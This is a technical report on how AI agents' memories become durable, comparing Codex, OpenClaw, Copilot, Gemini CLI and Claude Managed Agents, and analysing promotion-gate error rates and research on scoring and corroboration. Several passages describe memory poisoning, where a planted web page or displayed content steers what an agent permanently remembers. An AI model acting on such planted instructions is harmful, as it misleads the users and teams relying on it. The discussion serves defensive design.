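# Promotion gates for agent memory: how a deployed AI agent's lessons become durable, and how to audit them

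## What an agent keeps between tasks: notes, memories, procedures and weights

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or gets stuck. The model itself does not change between tasks. It can use what it worked out about a project yesterday only if the surrounding software saved that information and includes it in the model's input today.

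By 2026, several well-known agents came with software that saved lessons between tasks. Some of these lessons stay true and useful for months, but others are misreadings, were true only for an afternoon, or come from a web page where a stranger planted them. Promotion means making a lesson durable, so that later runs depend on it. A lesson up for promotion is a candidate, and a promotion gate is the rule, test or reviewer that promotes the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person.

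How strict a gate should be depends a lot on where the lesson would be stored. Suppose a coding agent is working in a company's repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. It runs the tests, and they all fail with a connection error. The agent finds that the tests expect a database, which the team runs in a container (a packaged program that a developer starts with one command). It starts the container and the tests pass. The agent has now learned that the tests in this repository need the database container running. This lesson can be stored in four places.

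### The context window and working notes

At first the lesson is only in the context window, the text that the model reads at each step, including the request, the output of its commands and its own earlier messages. On a long task the agent may also write itself a plan or a scratch file. In this report, "working notes" means text of this kind, which an agent keeps for the current task or session and which later sessions do not load by default.

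A working note lasts for one session at most. It can be lost sooner, because agent software usually condenses the older part of the context window into a summary when the window fills up, and a detail like the container can drop out halfway through the job. The note affects only that run, anyone who can open the session can read it, and nobody has to remove it. According to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for the hosted service Claude Managed Agents, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and the state the agent built up disappears when the session ends.

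The transcript normally survives, though, even when the next session does not load it. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of these sessions until the customer deletes them. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, records every session on the user's machine, according to Google's *Auto Memory*. Memory software reads such transcripts later, so a lesson can become durable a day after a session that the user considers finished.

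The border between working notes and durable memory is not always sharp. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, writes its observations to a dated file each day. According to its *Memory overview*, the files for today and yesterday load automatically when the user starts a new session, while older ones remain searchable. A note the agent writes on Monday can therefore influence Tuesday's work without passing any gate, but from Wednesday on it matters only if a search retrieves it.

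### Durable memory

Durable memory is stored text that later sessions load or retrieve, and that therefore changes later behaviour. In the example, it might be one line in a file, such as "Start the database container before running the tests." Later sessions then don't have to rediscover this. But if the team switches to a test database that needs no container, the agent will keep starting the unused container, and when tests fail for some other reason, it may look for the fault in the wrong place.

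How long a memory lasts varies by product. GitHub deletes any memory that its coding assistant, Copilot, leaves unused for 28 days. Anthropic describes no such expiry for live memories in Managed Agents and advises customers to prune stale ones themselves. An expiry rule based only on use detects disuse rather than error, so it would never remove a wrong lesson that the agent consults every day. GitHub reduces this risk by resetting the timer when Copilot has both successfully validated and used an entry.

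The line's scope determines which runs it affects. Copilot distinguishes facts about a repository, which it applies for everyone who uses Copilot Memory there, from a user's preferences, which follow that user across repositories. The container lesson belongs with the repository facts, where it would reach colleagues who never saw the session it came from. If it were stored by mistake as a personal preference, it would follow one developer into projects where it is false. Because the same lesson can be worth storing at one scope but not at another, the person approving it needs to know the scope. The permission prompt for storing a memory now shows the scope, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

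Durable memory is ordinary text, so it is easy to read, but removing it is a little harder. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that telling Copilot to forget something only downvotes the memory. To delete it permanently, the user has to use the settings on GitHub. Copies can also remain in other agents. OpenClaw can import the memory files of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code and an agent named Hermes, and it leaves the originals unchanged. If a developer later corrects a line in Codex's memory, the old version remains in OpenClaw's imported copy.

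The model usually acts on a memory it reads, but nothing forces it to. A rule such as "Never run the tests against the production database" therefore shouldn't depend on a memory file alone. OpenClaw warns that memory can preserve the context of an approval but doesn't enforce policy, and it points users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard limits.

### Procedures

A procedure is a stored way of doing a task, written as instructions, a script or both. Many products call it a skill. Here it could be a short script that starts the container, waits until the database accepts connections, runs the tests and shuts the container down, with a page of text that explains when to use it. Codex and Gemini CLI both store a skill as a folder containing a `SKILL.md` file.

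The folder lasts until someone deletes it. The agent uses it only when a task seems to call for it, so it affects fewer runs than a line that every session loads. Its effect on those runs is stronger, because a script already contains the commands, while a sentence about containers leaves the model to work out what to do. If the script also wipes the database before each run, as a test script might, and someone's settings point it at the wrong database, that data is lost. Anyone with access to the folder can read the procedure, but judging a script takes more skill and patience than judging a sentence.

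A user removes a procedure by deleting it or switching it off. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists an on-off setting for each skill in Codex and a separate category of approval prompt for the scripts that skills contain. The approval prompt is useful because it appears just before a script runs, whatever gate the skill passed when it was added.

### Weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. A weight update either changes those numbers through training or trains a small add-on set that the software loads alongside the unchanged model. In principle, an operator could collect the transcripts in which the container solved the problem and train the model on them until it starts the container unprompted.

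A lesson trained into the weights lasts for as long as anyone runs that version of the model, and it affects every run of that version, including work in repositories that have no database. If the lesson is in an add-on, it affects only the runs that load the add-on. Nobody can read the lesson in the weights, so people can only test how the model behaves and infer what it learned. To remove the lesson, the operator has to go back to an earlier version, drop the add-on or train again, and each of these also disturbs whatever else the update taught. Such updates reach users through a release process, which is more involved than editing a file.

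Even if true, the container lesson is a bad fit for the model's weights because it applies to only one repository, can change any week, and is very easy to look up. A more general habit, such as checking for a missing service when every test fails with a connection error, would be a better candidate because it applies in most places where the model might work.

### Codex: from finished session to memory file

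Codex is a good case to follow in full because OpenAI has published both user documentation and the code. It has two separate kinds of durable text: memories, which a background process writes from old sessions, and instruction files, which people write. According to the user documentation, OpenAI's *Memories*, the memory feature is off by default and was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The README that accompanies the code, OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), describes the steps for writing memories.

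The process starts when a user opens a new session, and it reviews earlier sessions in the background. It runs only if the memory feature is on, the local database is available, and the new session is neither temporary nor the work of a sub-agent (a helper that another agent launched). Each earlier session must come from an approved interactive source, and no other worker may be processing it. The default settings also require the earlier session to be no more than 30 days old and to have been idle for at least six hours. They limit Codex to 16 sessions per startup and make it skip the pass if less than 25% of the user's usage allowance remains.

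The six-hour wait keeps Codex from summarising work that is still in progress, but it also delays lessons. If the agent learns about the container on Monday afternoon, a session that starts an hour later won't have that lesson. The first session on Tuesday morning triggers the extraction, but because the extraction runs in the background, the lesson probably won't help until the session after that.

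Codex then extracts memories from each session separately. It filters the transcript down to the parts relevant to memory and sends them to a model, which must return a detailed raw memory and a compact summary, and can add a short label. Codex redacts secrets from these fields and saves the result in its database. If the model finds nothing worth keeping, Codex records a success with no output. Much of the judgement about what to keep happens in this step, where the model reads one session without comparing it with others that might contradict it.

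Consolidation combines memories from different sessions. Codex takes a lock so that only one consolidation runs at a time, then loads up to 256 raw memories by default. It leaves out any that have gone unused for more than 30 days. If a memory has no recorded use, Codex counts from the day it was created, so new memories aren't excluded for lack of use. It ranks the rest by how often it has used them and then by how recent they are. Codex writes the selected memories to one merged file, and a summary file for each session, under `~/.codex/memories/` on the user's machine. It then compares that folder with a snapshot from the last successful pass and stops if nothing has changed.

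If something has changed, Codex starts a consolidation agent, which reads the list of differences and updates `MEMORY.md`, a shorter `memory_summary.md` and a folder of skills, all meant for later use. One background pass can therefore produce procedures as well as memories. According to util6's *Memory Writing Agent*, a repost of the agent's prompt, Codex always loads the short summary. The prompt's stated aims are to understand the user without repeated instructions, solve similar tasks in fewer steps, reuse proven workflows and avoid known failures.

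The consolidation agent runs without approval prompts. It has no network access, can write only to local files, and cannot delegate to other agents. These restrictions limit what it can do during the pass but do little to control what it writes, and no person has to review the new text before the next session loads it. A user can open the files afterwards, but OpenAI calls them generated state and advises against relying on hand edits as the main means of control.

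The inputs to memory generation matter for the same reason. Codex has a setting that excludes sessions that used web search or outside tools, but it is off by default, so a page the agent read while looking up the connection error can contribute to what Codex remembers. Someone could write such a page as an attempt at memory poisoning, which means deliberately getting a harmful item into an agent's durable memory. An optional feature named Chronicle also builds memories from recordings of the user's screen. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on*, OpenAI warns that Chronicle raises the risk of malicious instructions arriving through displayed websites and that it stores memories unencrypted on the device. OpenAI's *Chronicle* advises users to pause the feature before meetings or when they view sensitive content.

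Deleting the memory files does not guarantee that a lesson is gone, because Codex could extract it again from the old threads, which are still there. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a debugging command that wipes all memory state and marks the existing threads so that Codex does not summarise them again. The reset option in the ordinary menu clears the database records and memory folders but leaves the old threads in place, according to an unofficial Chinese walkthrough, *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*.

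According to OpenAI's *Customization*, a developer can keep one global instruction file, named `AGENTS.md`, for personal working habits, and a team can check others into the repository for rules about the code. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex combines the project's files. It walks from the top folder of the project down to the folder where the user is working, takes at most one file from each, and joins them in that order, so the nearest file comes last and overrides the others. By default, it stops adding files at 32 KiB, so a long file at the top can leave no room for the more specific ones below it.

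OpenAI tells users to put rules that must always apply in `AGENTS.md` or checked-in documentation, and to treat memories as a helpful aid to recall. On that advice, the container lesson belongs in the repository's `AGENTS.md` if the team depends on it. There it gets the same review as the team's code, and every colleague's copy of Codex loads it. The generated memory stays on one developer's machine and saves that developer some time. `AGENTS.md` was still in use in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* gave it as the place for custom review rules.

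### How other products draw the line

Four other products differ widely in who makes the decision. In Claude Managed Agents, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session. Each appears to the agent as a folder. By default the agent can write to a store, and whatever it writes persists, but the developer can make a store read-only. Anthropic records each change as a separate version, so customers can inspect the history. It also offers an optional tidying job that, according to Anthropic's *Dreams*, produces a new store and leaves the original unchanged.

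OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a scheduled job that scores candidates from the daily notes and moves selected material into the long-term file `MEMORY.md`, by default at 3 a.m. OpenClaw described this job as opt-in in May 2026, but by November it was on by default, so nightly promotion could have started for an owner who never changed the setting. Gemini CLI's experimental Auto Memory, which is off by default, drafts candidates from old sessions and holds them in an inbox until the user accepts them. Copilot saves facts as it works and checks their citations to the code before using them. GitHub (2026) judged this simpler than curating the whole store in advance.

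| Product | Where notes go | What becomes durable | Who decides | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | The session's context, or files in an attached memory store | Whatever the agent writes to a writable store | The agent, within the stores that the developer made writable | Anthropic |
| OpenClaw | A dated file for each day | Entries in `MEMORY.md` (facts and decisions) and `USER.md` (preferences) | A scheduled scoring job; also the agent, when it records a fact directly | OpenClaw |
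| Gemini CLI | Local session transcripts, then drafts in a project inbox | Memory changes and skills that the user accepts | The user; the agent can also save what a user explicitly tells it to | Google |
| GitHub Copilot | The current session; in VS Code, local memory files as well | Repository facts and user preferences, both with citations | Copilot, during work that a user with Copilot Memory started; for repository facts, that user needs write access | GitHub |

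None of the memory documentation for these four products, or for Codex, describes changing a model's weights from one customer's notes. This was true in June 2026 for Codex and Copilot, in August for Gemini CLI, and in November for Claude Managed Agents and OpenClaw. OpenClaw's documentation is the most explicit, stating that its model remembers only what the software saves to disk. A vendor could still train a future general model on customers' transcripts. The vendor's data terms govern such training, which is a different process from an agent learning one customer's habits.

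### The gate and its two errors

A gate can be written as a function. It takes a candidate *c* and the evidence *e* for it, and returns one of three answers:

*g*(*c*, *e*) ∈ {promote, reject, review}

The evidence might be the transcript, the number of sessions in which the lesson came up, a test result, or the candidate's provenance, meaning the record of its source, session, author and support. Existing products make only some of the possible decisions. A writable store in Claude Managed Agents in effect promotes every candidate. Codex's pipeline promotes or drops candidates without ever sending them for review, while the Gemini CLI inbox sends a person every candidate that its extraction agent drafts.

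A gate fails when it promotes a bad candidate (a false promotion) or rejects a good one (a false rejection). A false promotion does more harm, because it affects every run that loads the item until somebody notices. After a false rejection, a later session has to learn about the container again, which gives the lesson another chance at promotion.

The promotion threshold should depend on the relative sizes of the possible harm and benefit. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is good, *b* the benefit of promoting a good one and *h* the harm of promoting a bad one, with rejection counting as zero. Promotion is better than rejection on average when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently when *p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*). If *h* is nine times *b*, the gate should promote a candidate only when *p* is above 90%.

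If a reviewer is always right and their time is worth *r* per item, review beats rejection when *p* > *r*/*b* and beats promotion when *p* < 1 − *r*/*h*. With *b* = 1, *h* = 9 and *r* = 0.3, a person should review every lesson with *p* between 30% and about 97%. That range shrinks to nothing when *r* reaches 0.9. Moving a lesson from a note towards the weights raises both *b* and *h*, since more runs depend on it, but *h* presumably rises faster because removal gets harder. Evidence that justifies adding a line to a file could then fall well short of justifying a weight update.

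To measure a gate, someone has to sort its candidates into good ones, which deserved promotion, and bad ones. Take 100 candidates, of which 40 are good:

| The gate's answer | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Review | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Reject | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false-promotion rate is the share of promoted items that should not have been promoted, here 3 of 30, or 10%. Recall is the share of good candidates that get through. It is 27 of 40, or 67.5%, counting only those the gate promoted directly, and 37 of 40, or 92.5%, including those it sent to review. The review burden is the share of all candidates that the gate sends to a person, here 50%.

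The higher recall figure assumes that the reviewer approves all ten good items in the pile, which also holds 40 bad ones. If the reviewer also approves one in ten of the bad items, that adds four errors, and the false-promotion rate for the whole process becomes 7 of 44, or about 16%. If the reviewer approves everything, the rate rises to 43 of 80, or about 54%, with recall still at 92.5%. A low false-promotion rate for the gate alone is therefore not very informative until somebody has also measured the reviewer's error rate.

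The false-promotion rate also depends on the proportion of good candidates. This gate directly promotes 67.5% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. At the same rates, if only 10 candidates in 100 are good, it promotes 6.75 good items and 4.5 bad ones on average, and the false-promotion rate rises from 10% to 40%. A vendor's figure from tidy test projects may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a messy repository.

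Recall is harder to check than the other measures because someone has to look at what the gate rejected. OpenClaw's reports count rejected candidates by category but leave out their text. When Codex's extraction model finds nothing useful in a session, there is no candidate on file, so a reviewer checking whether the container lesson was lost there would have to read the transcript.

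## Promotion by score: usefulness, recurrence and consistency

Scoring is the easiest kind of gate to run because nobody has to review the candidates. Software computes a number for each one, promotes those above a threshold and drops the others. The first reason to use scoring is the volume of candidates. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,500 candidate memories from 30 conversations, or 50 per conversation. At thirty seconds each, a person would need 25 minutes to review the candidates from one conversation, which could be longer than the conversation itself. In one of the paper's analyses, only 36 candidates in 100 deserved a place in memory, so the reviewer would spend most of that time on material the agent doesn't need.

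The other argument for using a score is that people can see how it was reached. With a weighted sum, a developer can see how much each signal contributed and work out in advance what changing a weight or threshold would do. If an operator instead asks a language model to decide what to keep, it is hard to find out why a particular line got in.

### Dreaming: a nightly sweep in three phases

OpenClaw's nightly "dreaming" job has three phases. The light phase reads recent daily notes, session transcripts and the record of recent memory searches, removes duplicates, and stages candidate lines. The REM phase summarises recurring themes. Both phases record signals that can slightly raise a candidate's score later, but only the deep phase writes to `MEMORY.md`.

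The deep phase scores each candidate on six signals. Suppose the candidate is the lesson about starting the database container before the tests, with the example values below:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Example value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Average quality of the match when a search retrieves the note | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| Frequency | How many short-term signals the note has accumulated | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
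| Query diversity | How many distinct queries have retrieved it | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| Recency | Freshness, which decays with time | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Consolidation | Recurrence over several days | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Conceptual richness | Density of concept tags | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.767 |

A candidate must meet three thresholds to be promoted. OpenClaw's *Memory*, the reference page for its memory commands, gives the default minimums as a score of 0.75, three recalls and three distinct queries. A note with a score of 0.9 is not promoted if only two distinct queries have retrieved it.

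If the container lesson meets the two count thresholds, its score of 0.767 gets it promoted under the defaults. It fails if the owner runs the promotion command by hand with a stricter minimum score of 0.8. If the owner's later searches then retrieve the note through more varied queries and its query diversity rises to 1.0, its score rises by 0.06 to 0.827, and it passes the stricter gate too. The lesson would have gained the same 0.06 if the team had stopped using the container the week before, because query diversity doesn't measure whether a lesson is still true.

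The score also falls as a note ages. Recency has a default half-life of 14 days, so a note with a recency of 0.9 is about two days old. If the other signals stay the same and no boost from the earlier phases applies, the lesson's score falls below 0.75 about three days later. A true lesson that matters only at the end of each month would be hard to promote, since the default maximum age is 30 days.

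Before adding lines that pass the thresholds to the file, the software rereads the daily note, so that it doesn't promote text the owner has since deleted, and leaves out candidates from untrusted sources. It then gives the remaining candidates and the current `MEMORY.md` to a model that has no tools. The model decides whether to add each candidate, merge it with an existing entry or replace an entry with it. It returns only these decisions, and the software builds the entries from the source notes, with a default limit of 160 tokens (word fragments) for each promoted snippet. Limiting the model to these decisions is sensible because it prevents the model from introducing a new claim in the last step.

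The model could still drop good entries, so OpenClaw checks each rewrite. By default, it rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the earlier entries. The new file must also keep the source reference of every promoted candidate and stay within its size limit. If a rewrite fails these checks, or no model is available, OpenClaw adds the new entries to the end of the file instead. It saves the previous file before changing anything.

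With 40 earlier entries, the limit allows a rewrite to remove ten. A limit is useful because models' deletions are often wrong. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, had 20 models update a correct set of memories using the latest conversation. On average, 84.1% of the deletions by open-weight models and 78.1% of those by proprietary models were wrong. But the limit applies to each rewrite separately, so it protects the file less against a series of mediocre rewrites than against one very bad one. If four rewrites in a row removed as much as they could and added nothing, the 40 entries would shrink to 30, 23, 18 and then 14.

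An owner can see the score breakdown of any eligible candidate with a single command, `promote-explain`, which largely supports the claim about explainability, at least for the score. It is harder to reconstruct why the model then merged two entries, although the diary file `DREAMS.md` records counts and short highlights of what changed.

### What frequent recall measures

Five of the six signals, with 94% of the weight, come from retrieval and timing, so a note is promoted mainly because searches keep finding it. That is decent evidence that the agent will look for it again, and if the note is in `MEMORY.md`, the agent doesn't need to search for it.

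Frequent recall is much weaker evidence that the note is right, and sometimes a note gets more use because it is wrong. Suppose the container note has gone stale and the tests fail for some other reason. The agent finds the note, follows it and gets nowhere, so it searches again in different words and finds the same note. This adds to the note's counts of recalls and distinct queries, when a correct fix would have ended the searching. OpenClaw strips recalled text from transcripts before it learns from them, so the note can't come back as a fresh candidate, but the recalls still count towards the original note's score.

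Other systems rely on recurrence more directly. *RecMem* (2026) groups similar interactions and turns a group into long-term memory when it reaches a set size. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations that researchers use to test memory, a size of five worked best, with an accuracy of 81.1. At six it fell to 78.9, which the paper puts down partly to recurring patterns that hadn't yet reached long-term memory when a question needed them, and partly to larger groups being harder to summarise without losing details. This is a useful result about when to consolidate. The threshold comes from how well the system answers questions about the conversations, though, and five mentions of a false belief would trigger consolidation just as five mentions of a true one would. (Repetition is weak evidence in general, because the repeats can all go back to one source.)

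Mody, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CraniMem*, combined recurrence with a model's judgement of value. A model rates each item for importance, surprise and emotion, and the average of the three is its base utility. The promotion score is

replay score = base utility × (1 + *α* × frequency bonus)

where the bonus rises with repeated access and repeated mentions of the same entities, and *α* sets how much it counts. Items above a threshold move into a long-term graph of facts. The test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages, first with clean input and then with irrelevant snippets mixed in. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the irrelevant snippets, CraniMem reached an F1 of 0.312. The memory product Mem0 reached 0.198, and plain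 retrieval from stored text 0.068. CraniMem also lost the least when the snippets came in, 0.011 against 0.036 and 0.027, but it took 112 seconds per turn where Mem0 took about 10.

Mody and colleagues acknowledge that 100 questions limit the statistical strength of their results. A bigger limitation for a promotion gate is that the added snippets were unrelated to the task. Keeping out irrelevant text is worthwhile, but a lesson about the right repository that gives the wrong command would be a harder test.

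### A-MAC: learning the weights from labelled examples

The weights in OpenClaw's formula are fixed numbers that its developers chose. A-MAC, the system in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, learns them from examples. It gives a candidate *m* the score

*S*(*m*) = *w*₁*U* + *w*₂*C* + *w*₃*N* + *w*₄*R* + *w*₅*T*

where every criterion runs from 0 to 1, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The criteria are:

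- Utility (*U*): a language model rates how likely the memory is to help later.
- Confidence (*C*): how much of the candidate's wording appears, in the same order, in an earlier turn of the conversation.
- Novelty (*N*): 1 minus the candidate's similarity to the closest memory already in the store.
- Recency (*R*): a value that halves about every 69 hours.
- Type prior (*T*): simple rules that favour stable kinds of information, such as preferences, over passing states.

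A-MAC's weights and threshold come from a grid search on conversations labelled with which candidates belonged in memory. The search kept the combination with the best average F1 in five-fold cross-validation. When a new candidate contradicts a similar stored memory, A-MAC favours whichever has the higher score and merges the two.

A-MAC was tested on 225 held-out candidates from LoCoMo against random admission, equal weights and three existing memory systems. Of those three, MemGPT and MemoryBank use fixed-weight formulas that score recency and importance, with MemoryBank also scoring relevance. A-mem has a language model write structured attributes for each memory.

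| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random admission | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| MemGPT | 0.316 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| MemoryBank | 0.368 | 0.583 | 0.452 |
| Equal weights | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.476 |
| A-mem | 0.371 | 1.000 | 0.541 |
| A-MAC | 0.417 | 0.972 | 0.583 |

A-MAC has the best F1, and at 2.6 seconds per candidate it is 31% faster than A-mem. But its precision is only 0.417, which means that about 58% of the items it promoted should have stayed out (the false-promotion rate). These items are mostly unneeded rather than false, because the labels are based on what later tasks need.

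The threshold analysis, which used the training data, shows how little the gate filters. Of every 100 candidates, 36 deserved promotion. The best threshold, 0.55, promoted 34 of them, but also 49 of the 64 that didn't deserve it. Its F1 was 0.571, compared with 0.529 for promoting everything. Raising the threshold to 0.70 didn't help, because recall fell to 0.444 and precision was only 0.381.

It isn't clear how well the weights carry over to other material either. A-MAC's F1 was 0.482 on personal conversations and 0.338 on professional ones. Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence that the weights transfer without retuning, and suggest that people state preferences more explicitly in personal conversations. But the headline F1 of 0.583 is higher than both domain figures, and the F1 for two groups combined always lies between their separate F1s. The three figures therefore can't all come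 from the same decisions on the same 225 candidates. For a coding agent, the professional figure is probably more relevant.

The researchers also removed each criterion in turn. Removing the type prior lowered F1 by 0.107, to the level reached with equal weights. Removing confidence, the only criterion that compares a candidate with its source, lowered it by just 0.015. On a benchmark that rewards useful memories, checking whether the source supports a memory barely improves the score, so a procedure that learns weights from such a benchmark's labels will probably give that check little weight.

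Even a large weight on confidence wouldn't fix this, because the criterion counts matching words. If the turn is "Alice graduated in 2012" and the candidate is "Alice graduated in 2015", three of the four words match in order, so the false candidate scores 0.75 where the true one would score 1. With equal weights, the wrong year lowers its total score by 0.05, which a slightly higher novelty score can offset.

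### ConsistencyGate: asking the model several times

The example of Alice's graduation comes from Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, who built a gate for this kind of error. They argue that a false fact can be as relevant, novel and recent as the true one, so a gate that scores usefulness can't tell them apart. (They list A-MAC among these gates and don't mention its confidence criterion, though given how little that criterion contributed, the argument mostly survives.)

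ConsistencyGate gives a language model the source text and the candidate fact, and asks how strongly the source supports the fact, from 0 to 1. It repeats the question *K* times and averages the answers *s*₁ to *s*_K:

*p̂* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*_K) / *K*

It promotes the candidate if *p̂* reaches a threshold *τ*. The recommended settings are *K* = 5 and *τ* = 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested it on three sets of facts, each half correct and half corrupted. The synthetic set had 1,000 correct and 1,000 corrupted facts, which a model generated from five short texts such as a recipe and a library record. The other two sets used real conversation datasets, with 50 pairs of facts from LoCoMo and 41 from Multi-Session Chat. Each pair had a true fact and a copy in which a model had changed one detail, such as turning a move from Sweden into a move from Germany. One baseline admitted every fact to memory, and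 the other admitted each fact at random with a probability of 0.6. The table gives contamination, the share of admitted facts that were false, for the main model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Test set | Contamination, admit everything | Contamination, random | Contamination, ConsistencyGate | Correct facts the gate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 100% |
| LoCoMo | 50% | 47.7% | 34.1% | 58% |
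| Multi-Session Chat | 50% | 49.3% | 36.7% | 93% |

Zhang and Li treat the synthetic result as an upper bound, since the texts were short and unambiguous and models from the same family generated and checked the facts. On the real conversations the gate clearly beat chance, but the reported rates imply that it admitted 15 of the 50 corrupted LoCoMo facts and 22 of the 41 from Multi-Session Chat. It also rejected 42% of the correct LoCoMo facts, mostly because people had stated them indirectly or spread them over several turns. The gate could also look up the right answers, because the researchers had put the correct facts into the agent's memory before the test, which nobody does in ordinary use.

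On LoCoMo, contamination fell to about 19% with Gemma4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B, which also kept slightly more of the correct facts (60% and 68%).

Asking more questions about each fact made very little difference. On the synthetic set, going from one question to ten raised precision from 0.931 to 0.944 with the main model and didn't change it with Llama-3.3-70B. This would be expected if the remaining errors are consistent, because averaging removes random variation between answers but not a consistent bias. If a model tends to rate a false fact at 0.9, five questions will put it past the threshold more reliably than one. In the paper's examples, the corrupted fact "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together" averaged 1.00, the maximum, while the correct fact "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" averaged 0.00. In these experiments the same model extracted the facts and checked them, so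 it could easily repeat a misreading from the first step in the second.

Some of the apparent errors are probably errors in the benchmark. The gate also gave 1.00 to "Melanie is into pottery", which the benchmark labels as corrupted even though the agent's memory lists pottery among Melanie's hobbies.

Zhang and Li concede that consistency is a proxy for correctness and can't replace authoritative fact-checking. They also warn that users may mistake filtered memory for verified memory. They recommend the gate for facts from documents and tool output, where the evidence is in one place, and present it as a complement to A-MAC.

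That advice covers part of the container lesson. The agent's transcript contains the connection error, the command that started the container and the passing tests, and a model could confirm each of these. But the lesson is that the tests in this repository need the container, and no single line of output shows that. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) studies this gap, where evidence supports the pieces but not the memory made from them. In a controlled comparison, models accepted 65–88% of invalid memories when the history contained premises that made them plausible, and 0–10% when irrelevant history replaced those premises. The models could reject unsupported claims, but they often accepted invalid ones that fitted what they had read, and most of an agent's wrong lessons are presumably of that kind.

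### Four rules that a high score cannot offset

In a weighted sum, a candidate can make up for a bad mark on one criterion with good marks on the others. The instructions for annotating memories in DyadMem work differently. Except for records of single events, Tao and colleagues require every memory to pass four rules:

- Explicitness: someone stated or confirmed it in that turn of the conversation, so it isn't the assistant's guess.
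- Correct subject: it concerns the right person or thing.
- Future value: recalling it in a later session would change an answer, a decision or an action.
- Irreplaceability: the agent couldn't cheaply get it again from public knowledge, documents or live tools.

Under the instructions, some signals are never enough on their own to show that a memory is stable, including a single repetition and a single success or failure. The container lesson would probably fail these rules even with a high recall count, because it rests on one success and the agent can look it up if the repository's documentation already mentions the container.

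These rules seem closer to what an operator wants from a gate, and anyone can understand why a candidate was rejected. But somebody still has to judge whether a candidate passes. Tao and colleagues used the rules to prepare their data and did not test them as a gate, so there is no false-promotion rate to compare with A-MAC's.

Their benchmark does give a sense of what reaches a gate. It contains 3,065 synthetic histories, which nine annotators checked, and one of its tasks is to extract the memories from each session. Open-weight models found 15.1% of the correct entries on average, and proprietary models found 18.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest recall of the 20 models, at 24.3%. A gate can only score the candidates that an extraction step proposes, so if these figures hold for deployed agents, most of the lessons worth keeping never get a score.

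## Promotion by evidence: sources and independent support

Most memories are claims about the world, such as "these tests need the container" or "this customer wants invoices in euros." On one view, a gate should treat them as a careful person treats any other claim, promoting one only if independent evidence supports it, only for the circumstances that the evidence covers, and only after a search for evidence against it. A high frequency score does not ensure that a memory meets any of these conditions.

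### Five agents and one stale note

Suppose the team has switched to a test database that needs no container, but an old page in the repository still tells developers to start one. Over a week, five agents read the page, start the container, see the tests pass (as they would have anyway) and note that the tests need it. The memory store now holds five matching records from five agents in five sessions, but all of them trace back to the same outdated page.

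Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1, and a report supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by three, so five reports bring them to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all five copy one page, the odds reach only 3 to 1, or 75%, because the last four would have appeared whether or not the page was right. When a bad promotion does nine times as much harm as a good one does benefit, the gate should require a probability above 90%. Three independent reports are enough to pass it, but reports copied from one page stay at 75% however many there are.

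Reports can share a cause even if none was copied from another. Agents may work from the same prompt or rely on the same faulty tool, and agents that run the same model may misread a page in the same way. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that more than half of the unsupported rumours still passed a majority vote among five agents reading the same feed.

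A single agent can also produce false agreement by rewriting its own memories. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four memory systems an outdated answer and compared three histories. In the first, the system stored the answer once; in the second, it also searched for the answer six times; in the third, it also wrote a derived record after each search. Searching alone barely changed the old answer's share of the search results. Writing derived records raised that share sharply in all four systems, and those records kept crowding out a verified correction through 30 further searches.

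Their remedy groups records by ancestry and gives the model at most one from each family. It also drops records that a verified correction has replaced, and checks the answer against authoritative evidence. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy on 190 questions rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. Grouping alone would still have let one outdated record reach the model.

To group records in this way, software needs a definition of independence. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, who call the problem false corroboration, trace each record back to its original sources. If *R*(*u*) and *R*(*v*) are the sets of accepted original sources behind records *u* and *v*, the records are independent only if

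*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅

The five container notes share a source, so no two of them are independent, however differently the agents worded them. A record with no traceable source doesn't count as independent either. This definition is conservative, sometimes too conservative. If a sixth agent read the page and then also ran the tests without the container, its record would have two sources, the page and the test run. The record would fail the definition because it shares the page with the other five, even though its test run is the best evidence anyone has. He and Yu have tried their system only on 24 hand-written cases.

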